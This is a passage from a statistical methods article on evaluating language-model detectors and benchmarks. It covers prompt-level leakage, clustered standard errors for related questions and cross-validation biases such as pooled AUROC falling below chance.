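|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 0.33 | 0.83 |
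| 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.74 | 0.97 |

The last row uses the median ρ that Zhou and colleagues found on their coding problems. At that value, a classifier could score almost perfectly without being able to judge any program. In many medical datasets ρ is 1, because all of a patient's recordings have the same diagnosis. This may be one reason the leak inflated results more in Datta and Miranda Soberanis's voice recordings, by about 0.20, than for any of the three hallucination detectors.

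A classifier that already works well on new prompts has less to gain. To see why, suppose that its ordinary evidence and its memory of the prompts are independent and normally distributed. If z is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with a probability equal to the AUROC, the two sources combine as

z² = z₁² + z₂².

Suppose memorizing prompts is enough on its own to give an AUROC of 0.80. Under a response-level split, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.50 on new prompts would rise to 0.80, one with 0.70 would rise to 0.84, and one with 0.90 would rise to 0.94. The leak therefore narrows the gap between good and bad classifiers if all of them memorize prompts equally well. HARP fits this pattern, since it usually had the lowest AUROC on new questions and gained the most on average. But LOTUS gained more than ACT-ViT, even though LOTUS usually had the higher AUROC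 on new questions.

The number of responses per prompt matters mainly when it is small. If a share f of the responses goes into training, the chance that a test response has at least one training response from the same prompt is

1 − (1 − f)^(R − 1).

With f = 0.75, this is 75% for two responses per prompt, 98% for four and almost 100% for ten. In the uniform example, one training response per prompt gives half of the largest possible gain in AUROC, and four give 80%. Sampling each prompt only three or four times therefore gives little protection against the leak.

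More prompts should make the leak smaller, partly because a classifier trained on more prompts learns more that applies to new ones. In the simulations of Saeb and colleagues, adding people also made the leak smaller. The results for Qwen mostly follow this pattern.

| Question set | Eligible questions | HARP's gain | LOTUS's gain | ACT-ViT's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA-GP | 302 | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0.040 |
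| NQ-Open | 360 | 0.133 | 0.119 | 0.038 |
| TruthfulQA | 666 | 0.076 | 0.062 | 0.022 |
| TriviaQA | 6,316 | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The question sets also differ in other ways. The pattern is weaker for LLaMA, where HARP and ACT-ViT gained slightly more on TriviaQA than on TruthfulQA. Even with more than 6,000 eligible questions, the leak changed which detector ranked first.

Splitting by response is also most tempting with small datasets, because holding out whole prompts leaves few to test on. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) still kept all the solutions to a question together. It predicted whether a model's solution would succeed while the model was still writing it. In one test, on 134 hard mathematics questions with four solutions each, the method's AUROC was 0.16 higher than that of a simple moving average, but the 95% interval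 ran from 0.02 to 0.33.

A classifier's ability to memorise individual cases also affects the size of the leak. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured this on tabular data by putting copies of test rows in the training set. Roth divided the average gain in AUROC by its standard deviation across datasets. With 10% of rows duplicated, the result was 0.37 for naive Bayes, which treats each input separately, and 1.11 for decision trees, which can keep splitting the data until they fit single rows. Logistic regression was near the lower end, and random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers were near the upper end.

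Exact copies are an extreme case, since responses to the same prompt are usually similar but not identical. But the ordering fits the results of Karbalaie and colleagues, whose tree-based classifier gained far more from a record-level split than logistic regression did. The same ordering may also help explain why LOTUS, which uses a random forest, gained about twice as much as ACT-ViT. Input detail may matter too. When ACT-ViT used 100 token positions instead of 20, its gain with Qwen rose from 0.040 to 0.059 on TyDiQA-GP and from 0.022 to 0.025 on TruthfulQA, although differences this small could be due to chance.

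Recognising a prompt helps only if responses to the same prompt tend to have the same label. In *READER*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of 100 models had written a response. Every model answered each of 500 prompts once, so the prompt gives no information about which model wrote a response. They held out whole prompts, and the classifier identified the model from a single response 50.4% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. A response-level split might have lowered that figure, because all the training responses to a test response's prompt would have come from other models. A classifier that relied on the most similar training responses would then tend to name the wrong model, much as Kirin's probe tended to choose the wrong label.

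## Is the prompt the right unit to group by?

The variance formulas and the prompt-level split both assume that prompts are unrelated. That assumption fails for many benchmarks, which draw several prompts from one source. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about the same passage, and a multilingual test may translate one problem into ten languages. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that safety benchmarks are often built from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases.

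If a model misreads a passage, it will probably get several questions about that passage wrong. Error bars based on prompt averages are then too narrow for a claim about other passages, and a classifier tested on held-out questions may already have been trained on the passages those questions are about.

### Adding the source to the variance formula

Suppose an evaluator draws G sources at random, such as passages, writes m prompts about each, and collects R responses to each prompt. The between-prompt variance σ_b² now has two parts. One is σ_s², the variance between the average success rates of different sources, and the other is σ_p², the variance between prompts about the same source. The variance of the score is

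σ_s²/G + σ_p²/(Gm) + μ_w/(GmR).

More responses shrink only the last term, and more prompts per source shrink only the last two. More sources shrink all three.

In the uniform example, suppose the 100 prompts are five questions on each of 20 passages, and half of the between-prompt variance lies between passages. Then σ_s² and σ_p² are both 1/24, and with ten responses per prompt the variance is

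1/480 + 1/2,400 + 1/6,000 = 0.00267.

The standard error is 5.16 percentage points. Grouping by prompt gives 3.16, which is 39% too small, and pooling all 1,000 responses gives 1.58. The pooled figure is too small by a factor of 3.27 because ignoring the prompts shrinks the standard error by a factor of 2 and ignoring the passages shrinks it by a further factor of 1.63.

Unlimited responses to the same questions would reduce the standard error only to 5.00 points, and unlimited questions about the same 20 passages would reduce it to 4.56. With 100 passages and one question on each, it would be 3.16.

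The evaluator can get this standard error from the cluster-robust formula by using passages as the clusters.

### How much the error bars change

Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, first treating every question as independent and then grouping related questions. The standard errors in the table are in points on a 100-point scale.

| Benchmark | What the questions share | Questions | Groups | Ungrouped error | Grouped error | Ratio |
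|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | A maths problem, in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The square of the ratio is the design effect. By that measure, the 9,622 DROP questions are worth about 1,000 independent ones, the 2,500 MGSM questions about 700, and the 3,498 RACE-H questions about 2,900. RACE-H loses the least, partly because it has only about three questions per passage, compared with 16 for DROP. Its questions also seem less alike. If all groups were the same size, the ratios would imply a correlation of about 0.1 between questions on the same RACE-H passage, 0.3 between versions of an MGSM problem, and 0.5 between questions on the same DROP passage. Unequal groups would make the true correlations somewhat lower.

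These ratios are for related questions, whereas Chandrahas cites the threefold figure for repeated sampling. Repeated sampling can also have an effect that large, but it would take about 12 responses per prompt at the median intraclass correlation that Zhou and colleagues found on coding problems. An evaluator who collects one response to each DROP question avoids the error from repeated sampling, but still gets a standard error three times too small if they treat related questions as independent.

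Changing the grouping unit sometimes makes almost no difference. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how often 25 AI judges changed their verdicts on 880 items when the instructions were reworded, minus how often each judge disagreed with itself under identical instructions. The items came from only 335 source records. For example, 250 items that asked which of two passages better answered a query covered 50 topics. Resampling source records instead of items widened no interval by more than 0.002, on effects of about 0.04 to 0.18, and changed no conclusions.

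This is probably because each item contributes a difference between two agreement rates for the same judge. If a topic makes verdicts unstable, it lowers both rates, and much of its influence cancels out. Grouping the judges by developer mattered more. It raised the standard errors by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and two of the four effects no longer clearly exceeded the size the researchers had chosen as meaningful.

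Taking differences doesn't always remove the problem. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) compared two systems that answer questions about business data: an agent built around a small model, and a larger model with a plain prompt. On the same 80 test tasks, the agent's success rate was 23.7 points higher, with an interval from 11.2 to 37.5. When Lee resampled families of tasks made from the same template instead of single tasks, the interval included zero. The agent uses fixed rules to decide whether to answer, ask for clarification or refuse, so it probably succeeds or fails on whole families at once. Its advantage would then vary from family to family, and comparing the systems on the same tasks doesn't cancel that variation.

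An evaluator should therefore calculate the correlation within sources for the quantity being reported, whether a score or a difference between scores. This requires a record of each prompt's source. In an earlier version of their analysis, Bellibatlu and colleagues inferred the sources from item names. On two of the four tasks, the names didn't show which items shared a source, so regrouping left the intervals unchanged.

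### What a held-out prompt can still leak

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to predict whether a language model had answered a question about a scientist correctly. The benchmark, ScientistQA, has several questions about each scientist. Each question contributed one answer to the detectors' data, so a random split of the questions already kept every prompt on one side of the split. The researchers compared this split with one that also kept all questions about the same scientist together.

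The table gives their AUROCs for answers from Llama-3.1-8B. One detector removes keywords from the question and measures how the model's preference between two candidate answers changes. The other is a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations. The "known facts" rows cover questions where a separate check showed the model had the relevant knowledge.

| Questions | Detector | Split by person | Split by question |
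|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | Keyword removal | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Known facts | Activations | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| All | Keyword removal | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| All | Activations | 0.626 | 0.808 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the activation detector, a rise from 0.730 to 0.904 on the known facts and from 0.646 to 0.810 on all questions. By these figures, the leak raises the score by 0.17 on the known facts and 0.16 on all questions, compared with 0.14 and 0.18 by the other figures. The two detectors look almost equally good on the known facts when questions are split at random, but the keyword detector is clearly better on people they have not trained on.

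Tong and colleagues caution that the two columns also differ in validation method, with the person-level figures coming from five-fold cross-validation and the question-level ones from single held-out sets. This probably explains little of the gap, because the random splits leave no more data for training than five-fold cross-validation does. In addition, the keyword detector's AUROC rose by only 0.01 to 0.03 with the same change of method.

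The leak was much smaller in *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), which used linear probes to detect wrong answers to questions about company filings. One benchmark, TAT-QA, had 1,138 usable questions on 278 documents. Splitting the questions at random, so that a document could appear on both sides of the split, inflated the AUROC by at most 0.03. TAT-QA has about four questions per document and ScientistQA about three per person, so the number of related questions doesn't explain the difference. A linear probe may be less able to memorise individual sources than a neural network. It may also gain less from recognising a document if the model's errors depend mainly on the calculation each question requires.

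Comparing the two splits is worthwhile because the size of the leak is hard to predict. Baygin and colleagues also advise looking for test cases that are nearly identical to a training case.

### Choosing the unit

The unit should be the highest level at which new cases will differ from those already in the data. In the example with 20 passages, the right unit depends on whether new cases will use new passages.

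| What will be new | Standard error | Unit to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Only the responses | 1.29 points | Response |
| Questions about the same 20 passages | 2.42 points | Prompt |
| The passages | 5.16 points | Passage |

Grouping by prompt gives 3.16 points, which is wrong for all three. It is too small if the passages will be new. It is too large if they will stay the same, because it includes differences between passages that will not change. For new questions about the same passages, the evaluator should measure how far each prompt's average lies from its passage's average.

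A company whose chatbot answers questions about the same 20 policy documents every day can test a detector on new questions about documents from the training set. A company that sells the chatbot to other firms has to hold out whole documents, and probably whole firms.

The right unit can also be the whole benchmark. The probes in *Confidently Wrong* lost 0.07 to 0.16 in AUROC when they were trained on one financial benchmark and tested on another, several times the effect of splitting documents between the training and test sets. Holding out documents from TAT-QA shows how a probe will do on similar questions about other filings, but a developer who expects other kinds of financial questions needs to test on several benchmarks.

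Paraphrases and translations belong in the same group as the prompt they came from. Baygin and colleagues recommend forming the groups before splitting the data, so that an original and everything derived from it end up on the same side of the split. For a comparison between two conditions, the right grouping also depends on the level at which the evaluator assigned the conditions, as in the earlier discussion of when to adjust for clusters.

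### The cost of a higher unit

Grouping by passage instead of by prompt leaves fewer groups. With 20 passages, the standard error is uncertain by about 16%, and with five passages by about a third. The cluster-robust formula also tends to underestimate the standard error when there are few groups. Didenko and colleagues cite a guideline of at least about 50. With 20 passages, replacing 1.96 with 2.09, from Student's t distribution, widens the 95% interval in the example from ±10.1 to ±10.8 points. The Bayesian model that Bowyer and colleagues tested on grouped questions is another option.

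Having few groups can also make a test set unrepresentative. Lee kept each template family within one part of the data, so that no system could see a paraphrase of a test question during development. Only two families of ambiguous questions ended up in the test set, both about terms with no agreed definition. Every family about terms with two competing definitions went into the other parts, so the test never exercised the agent's main method of detecting ambiguity. An evaluator can reduce this risk by sorting the families by type and sampling families from each type.

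The choice of unit matters especially when a safety test finds no failures. Suppose none of 1,000 attack prompts made from 20 templates produces a harmful answer.

- If the prompts are independent, the upper 95% limit on the true success rate of such attacks is 0.3%.
- If prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 prompts are worth about 170, and the limit is roughly 1.8%.
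- If prompts from the same template always have the same result, there are only 20 independent observations, and the limit is 14%.

The test results can't show which of these is right, because all 1,000 outcomes are identical and estimating a correlation requires variation. The evaluator has to use an estimate from a similar test that had some failures, or report the whole range. The middle figure is also rough because it comes from putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent results, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* warns is only an approximation.

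With only three or four groups at the top level, no formula gives a reliable interval for new groups. It is better to report each group's score, limit the claim to those groups, and calculate the error bars at the next level down. If the choice between two levels is debatable, the evaluator can report both intervals, as Lee did.

### When groupings cross

One response can belong to two groups, neither of which contains the other. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) examined how language models answer survey questions when given a short biography. It paired each of 116 questions with up to 2,700 biographies, so two answers could share a question or a biography. To account for both, an analyst adds the variance clustered by question to the variance clustered by biography, then subtracts the variance clustered by question-biography pair, which the sum counts twice. In the paper, the large effects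 of ideology survived this correction, but several small effects of race and age did not.

MGSM is crossed as well, because every problem appears in every language. Miller groups by problem, which is enough for a claim about these ten languages. For a claim about other languages, the ten languages are a second set of clusters. If a model's average score varied between languages with a standard deviation of 10 points, this would add a standard error of 10/√10, or 3.2 points, about twice the 1.62 points from grouping by problem.

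A held-out case is new only if it shares neither group with the training data. Suppose a researcher holds out 50 of the 250 MGSM problems and two of the ten languages. The training set is the other 200 problems in the other eight languages, or 1,600 questions. The test set is the 50 held-out problems in the two held-out languages, or 100 questions. Each of the remaining 800 questions shares its problem with one set and its language with the other, so the researcher has to leave them out.

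Crossing can also make a comparison more precise. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), several models answered the same prompts, with an average of 20 answers per prompt. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, so for comparisons between different prompts, such as prompts in different languages, the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. Differences in prompt difficulty cancel in comparisons between models, so for those the paper shuffled the outcomes within each prompt instead of applying this sample-size correction.

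### When relatedness is a matter of degree

Prompts don't always come with labels showing which ones belong together. Two questions about the French Revolution may share only the topic, or one may be a light rewording of the other.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) groups prompts by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In all 15 benchmarks and subsets examined, the prompts were more clustered than random points would be. The method uses many possible numbers of groups and gives more weight to those that best explain the model's results. On four sets of attack prompts, there were 1.3 to 5.6 times as many prompts as groups. In most cases, the method predicted results on held-out prompts better than treating every prompt as separate.

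Its intervals don't show how well the model would do on new prompts, though. On one set of attacks, an ordinary interval for the model's score ran from 22% to 40%, while the new method's ran from 24% to 28%. An interval for attacks in general should be wider when there are fewer independent prompts. The new one is narrower because the method treats the groups as fixed and assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate, so the interval leaves out the variation between groups. The method also gives each group equal weight, which lowered the score from 31% to 26%.

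Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar results. An evaluator can check whether similarly worded prompts tend to have scores on the same side of the average. If they do, the evaluator can group prompts at several similarity thresholds and see how much the standard error changes.

Biologists have long had to deal with proteins and genes that are related to varying degrees when they design held-out tests. *Refnd* (2026) presents a tool that keeps similar sequences on the same side of a split. In one random split, 1,494 of the 1,725 test sequences closely resembled training sequences. Under random splits, a neural network's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.664, compared with 0.599 for a linear model, but this lead disappeared when the tool kept similar sequences together.

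A similarity threshold can link prompts in chains. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three have to stay together, even if A and C have little in common. A loose threshold can therefore join most of a benchmark into one group, while a strict one leaves related prompts on both sides of the train-test split. Software may also fail to enforce the threshold it was given, as *Refnd* found with a widely used clustering program. After splitting, the researcher should find the most similar training prompt for each test prompt, then check whether the detector's score falls without the test prompts that have the closest matches.

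## Should prompts be held out one at a time or in batches?

A researcher who tests a classifier on new prompts can hold out one prompt at a time or divide the prompts into a few batches. With hundreds of prompts, batches are usually better because they take far less computation and avoid two problems with AUROC. Holding out one cluster at a time makes more sense when there are only a few dozen clusters, as in many studies of patients.

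### The two procedures

Leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation works as follows for N prompts.

1. Set aside one prompt with all its responses.
2. Use only the other N − 1 prompts to fit everything that depends on the data. This includes the scaling of the inputs, the choice of which inputs to keep, the classifier and its settings, and the threshold above which it raises an alarm.
3. Score the responses to the held-out prompt without changing anything.
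4. Repeat until every prompt has had its turn, then calculate the result from the stored scores.

For grouped k-fold cross-validation, the researcher randomly divides the prompts into k batches of about equal size, then follows steps 1 to 4 but holds out a whole batch in each round. Liu and colleagues used five batches of 100 prompts to test their classifier, which identifies which of 100 models wrote a response. Each batch contained 10,000 responses, and in each round they fitted both the scaling and the classifier on the responses to the other 400 prompts.

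Scaling is easy to overlook because it doesn't use the labels. The hallucination detector LOTUS, from *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, clips extreme activations, subtracts the median and divides by a measure of spread. It calculates the clipping limits, median and spread from the training responses alone.

A researcher can check for mistakes by running the whole procedure on data that has no pattern to learn. In *The Detectability Gap*, the detectors fell to chance with shuffled labels and stayed within 0.06 of chance with random numbers as inputs.

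### Tuning inside the training set

Most classifiers have settings to choose, such as which layers of the language model to use. If a researcher tries several settings and reports the best test score, that score will probably be too high, because it is partly due to luck. Nested tuning avoids this. Within each training set, the researcher runs a second grouped cross-validation for every setting, picks the best setting, refits the classifier on the whole training set, and only then scores the held-out prompts.

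LOTUS shows how much such a choice can matter. It uses the same nine layers in both language models it tests. For LLaMA, the researchers also tried seven other nine-layer windows. The best window for each question set would have raised the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.916 on TruthfulQA and from 0.825 to 0.856 on TyDiQA-GP. They kept the original window. If they had reported the best ones, readers couldn't have told how much of the gain would carry over to new questions.

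Nested tuning multiplies the computing. Baygin and colleagues give the number of times a researcher has to train the classifier as

outer folds × (inner folds × settings + 1).

The table applies this to eight settings.

| Procedure | 30 patients | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one out, no tuning | 30 | 1,000 |
| Five batches, no tuning | 5 | 5 |
| Leave one out, tuned by leaving one out | 6,990 | 7,993,000 |
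| Leave one out, tuned with five batches | 1,230 | 41,000 |
| Five batches, tuned with five batches | 205 | 205 |

If each training run takes a minute, using five batches at both levels takes about three and a half hours. Leaving out one patient or prompt at a time at both levels takes five days for 30 patients and 15 years for 1,000 prompts.

Leaving one out does provide more training data. With five batches, each classifier trains on only 800 of the 1,000 prompts, or 24 of the 30 patients. LOTUS's results with smaller training sets suggest that this reduction matters mainly for the patients. On TyDiQA-GP with Qwen, increasing the training set from about 11 questions to 23 raised the AUROC from 0.741 to 0.840, while increasing it from about 113 to 226 raised the AUROC only from 0.863 to 0.878.

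### Folds with only one kind of result

AUROC is undefined for a fold whose responses are all correct or all wrong. With one problem per fold, about four out of five folds on the coding benchmark of Zhou and colleagues would have no AUROC for this reason. Each remaining fold would have at most six pairs of a correct and a wrong response. A fold of 20 problems would almost certainly contain many correct and many wrong responses.

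Averaging the AUROC over the usable single-prompt folds gives a within-prompt AUROC, which doesn't show whether the classifier can rank responses to different prompts.

The problem is often worse with patients, because all of one person's recordings have the same diagnosis, so every fold that holds out just one person is unusable. One solution is to hold out a patient and a healthy person together and compare their scores. With 15 of each, there are 225 such pairs.

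Accuracy and squared error don't have this problem, because each response has its own error. To get an AUROC from single-prompt folds, researchers usually pool the scores from all the folds, which biases the result.

### Why pooled scores can fall below chance

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) explains the bias. Holding out a positive case slightly lowers the share of positives in the training data, and holding out a negative case slightly raises it. A classifier that has learned little tends to predict close to the average of its training labels, so it gives held-out positives lower scores than held-out negatives. On random data, where the AUROC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose predictions follow the training average less closely, both averaged 0.48.

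Austin and colleagues held out individual cases, but the same arithmetic applies when we hold out all responses to a prompt together. Suppose a model answers four prompts ten times each, and a useless classifier predicts the average success rate in its training set for every response.

| Held-out prompt | Correct responses | Average of the other three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 36.7% |
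| 2 | 7 of 10 | 43.3% |
| 3 | 3 of 10 | 56.7% |
| 4 | 1 of 10 | 63.3% |

The prompts with the most correct responses get the lowest scores, so the pooled AUROC is 0.15. If the classifier instead predicts whichever result is more common in its training set, it classifies only 8 of the 40 responses correctly. On new prompts with an average success rate of 50%, the same classifier would have an AUROC of 0.5 and be right half the time.

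Adding prompts makes the shift smaller but doesn't remove the bias. Holding out prompt i changes the training average by (p̄ − p̂_i)/(N − 1), where p̂_i is the prompt's observed success rate and p̄ is the average over all N prompts. In the uniform example with 100 prompts and ten responses each, the shift is at most about half a percentage point. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the useless classifier would still get about 0.14. With five batches of 20 prompts, it would get about 0.44, because the batches have similar average success rates.

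These figures for prompts are calculations, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on classifiers of model output. The effect should be small for a classifier that works, because its scores vary by much more than half a point. Austin and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. On 49 datasets, mostly of 50 cases each, correcting the bias raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81, but classifiers with an AUROC already near 1 hardly changed. In four published medical analyses, the correction added 0.005 to 0.021.

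The bias can also distort tuning, which is another reason to hold out prompts in batches. It is strongest for heavily regularised classifiers, because their predictions stay close to the average, so leaving out one prompt at a time makes weaker regularisation look better than it is.

Several corrections are available.

- With batches, the researcher can calculate the AUROC within each batch and average the results. The useless classifier then gets exactly 0.5.
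- Sorting the prompts by success rate and spreading them evenly over the batches makes the training averages nearly equal.
- With single cases, Austin and colleagues also drop one random training case with the opposite label. For prompts, the equivalent would be to drop a prompt with one correct response out of ten when holding out a prompt with nine.

They advise against rescaling the scores afterwards to cancel the shift. On random data, rescaling gave one nearest-neighbour classifier an AUROC above 0.5 every time, and above 0.8 when one label was rare.

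### How large the test batches should be

Varoquaux, writing in Little and colleagues, advises against leave-one-out validation altogether. He recommends test sets of 10% to 20% of the data, with many random splits if more folds are needed. A single case gives a poor measure of error, and he argues that pooling the cases from all folds is not a valid fix. Each test case is also in the training sets of the other folds, so the pooled test set is not independent of the training data. The bias that Austin and colleagues describe is one result of this dependence.

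His advice means holding out 100 to 200 of 1,000 prompts at a time, which is easy. With 30 patients, though, it means holding out three to six, which is too few for a reliable AUROC in each fold. Leaving out one patient at a time is then reasonable if the researcher reports accuracy or squared error. It keeps nearly all the patients for training, and the result doesn't depend on a random division into batches.

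Little's objection to leaving out one subject at a time is that the results often vary widely, because people differ and studies recruit few of them. Holding out larger batches would not solve this, since a study of 30 people would still have only 30. The interval around the result should show how much the small sample limits precision.

### Putting an interval on the result

The simplest way to compute a confidence interval is to average the classifier's error on each held-out prompt, then apply the same methods as for a benchmark score. Suppose a classifier is right about 75% of responses in a benchmark with 100 prompts and ten responses each, and its accuracy on individual prompts has a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is then 2.0 points, compared with 1.4 points if the 1,000 responses are treated as independent.

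Even 2.0 may be too small, because the prompts' errors are not quite independent. Each prompt helps to train the classifiers that score the other prompts, so one unusual prompt can affect many errors at once. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, give the variance of the average error for n cases in k folds as

(a₁ + (n/k − 1)a₂ + (n − n/k)a₃)/n,

where a₁ is the variance of a single error, a₂ is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance of two errors in different folds. The usual interval assumes that a₂ and a₃ are zero.

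In one of their simulations, with 90 cases and 1,000 inputs, 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65. An average correlation of just 0.019 between the errors would produce that factor, because 1 + 89 × 0.019 is about 2.7. This is the design effect again, with the whole dataset as one cluster. If the overlap had the same effect on the detector with 100 prompts, its standard error would be 3.3 points instead of 2.0.

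A better formula can't fully solve this. As Bates and colleagues recount, Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation can't provide an unbiased estimate of its own variance. Bates and colleagues therefore repeat the process on parts of the data:

1. Hold out one fold and run cross-validation on the rest to predict the error.
2. Train on all of the rest and measure the actual average error on the held-out fold.
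3. Square the difference between the two, and subtract the part due to the limited size of the held-out fold.
4. Average the results over all folds and many random divisions of the data.

This estimates how far the cross-validated error typically is from the true error. In the simulation, it reduced the share of misses to about 13%. The method is also called nested cross-validation, although it is used to measure uncertainty rather than to choose settings. It requires about 1,000 times as much training as ordinary cross-validation. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) aims to reduce the computation for one family of models.

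Bates and colleagues assume independent cases and leave dependent data to future work. But if the prompts are independent, a researcher can treat each prompt and all its responses as one case. The method then gives an interval for the average error per prompt, though not for an AUROC, which isn't an average of separate errors. It is most worth using when there are few prompts and many inputs, as when a researcher trains a probe on thousands of activations from a hundred prompts. Bates and colleagues expect the usual intervals to work better with more cases per input and stronger regularisation.

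When there are plenty of prompts, setting some aside and never training on them is simpler. The usual standard error over those test prompts is then valid for the finished classifier. Cross-validation is less suited to measuring the error of one particular classifier. Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary linear regression, it estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than the error of the model actually trained. A separate test set does widen the interval. In the simulation with 90 cases, holding out 20% of them made it 2.24 times as wide as the usual interval, compared with 1.53 times for their method. A researcher with 1,000 prompts can more easily accept the extra width.

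### Correcting a response-level result

Researchers can also split by response, without holding out whole prompts, and then correct the error estimate. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* derives this correction for squared error when each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. For each held-out response, the researcher multiplies each training label's weight by that label's covariance with the held-out label, adds up the products and doubles the total. The researcher then averages the doubled totals and adds the result to the cross-validated error.

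In the uniform example, suppose a method predicts each response from the average of the other nine responses to the same prompt. Its cross-validated squared error is 1/6 + 1/54, or 0.185, which looks better than the 0.25 error from always predicting 50%. Each of the nine labels has a weight of 1/9 and a covariance of 1/12 with the held-out response, so the correction is 2 × 9 × 1/9 × 1/12, or 1/6, and the corrected error is 0.352. That is the expected error of using one prompt's average to predict responses to a different prompt, so on new prompts the method is worse than always predicting 50%.

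The correction lets a researcher train on almost all the data, but it requires an estimate of the covariances. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* extends it to classification error and to models such as neural networks. The paper's most general method for estimating the correction uses repeated simulation. According to the paper, this can take too much computing in realistic settings, so it also offers faster approximations for particular models. Neither the original correction nor the extension covers AUROC.

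*Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* criticises leaving out whole clusters because it fixes the number of folds and can give biased results when clusters differ greatly in size. These objections matter little for a benchmark with the same number of responses to every prompt, because the clusters are equal in size and the researcher can choose how many batches to divide the prompts into. Grouped k-fold, which holds out one batch at a time, also works with any measure and needs no model of the correlations, so it is more practical for most evaluations.
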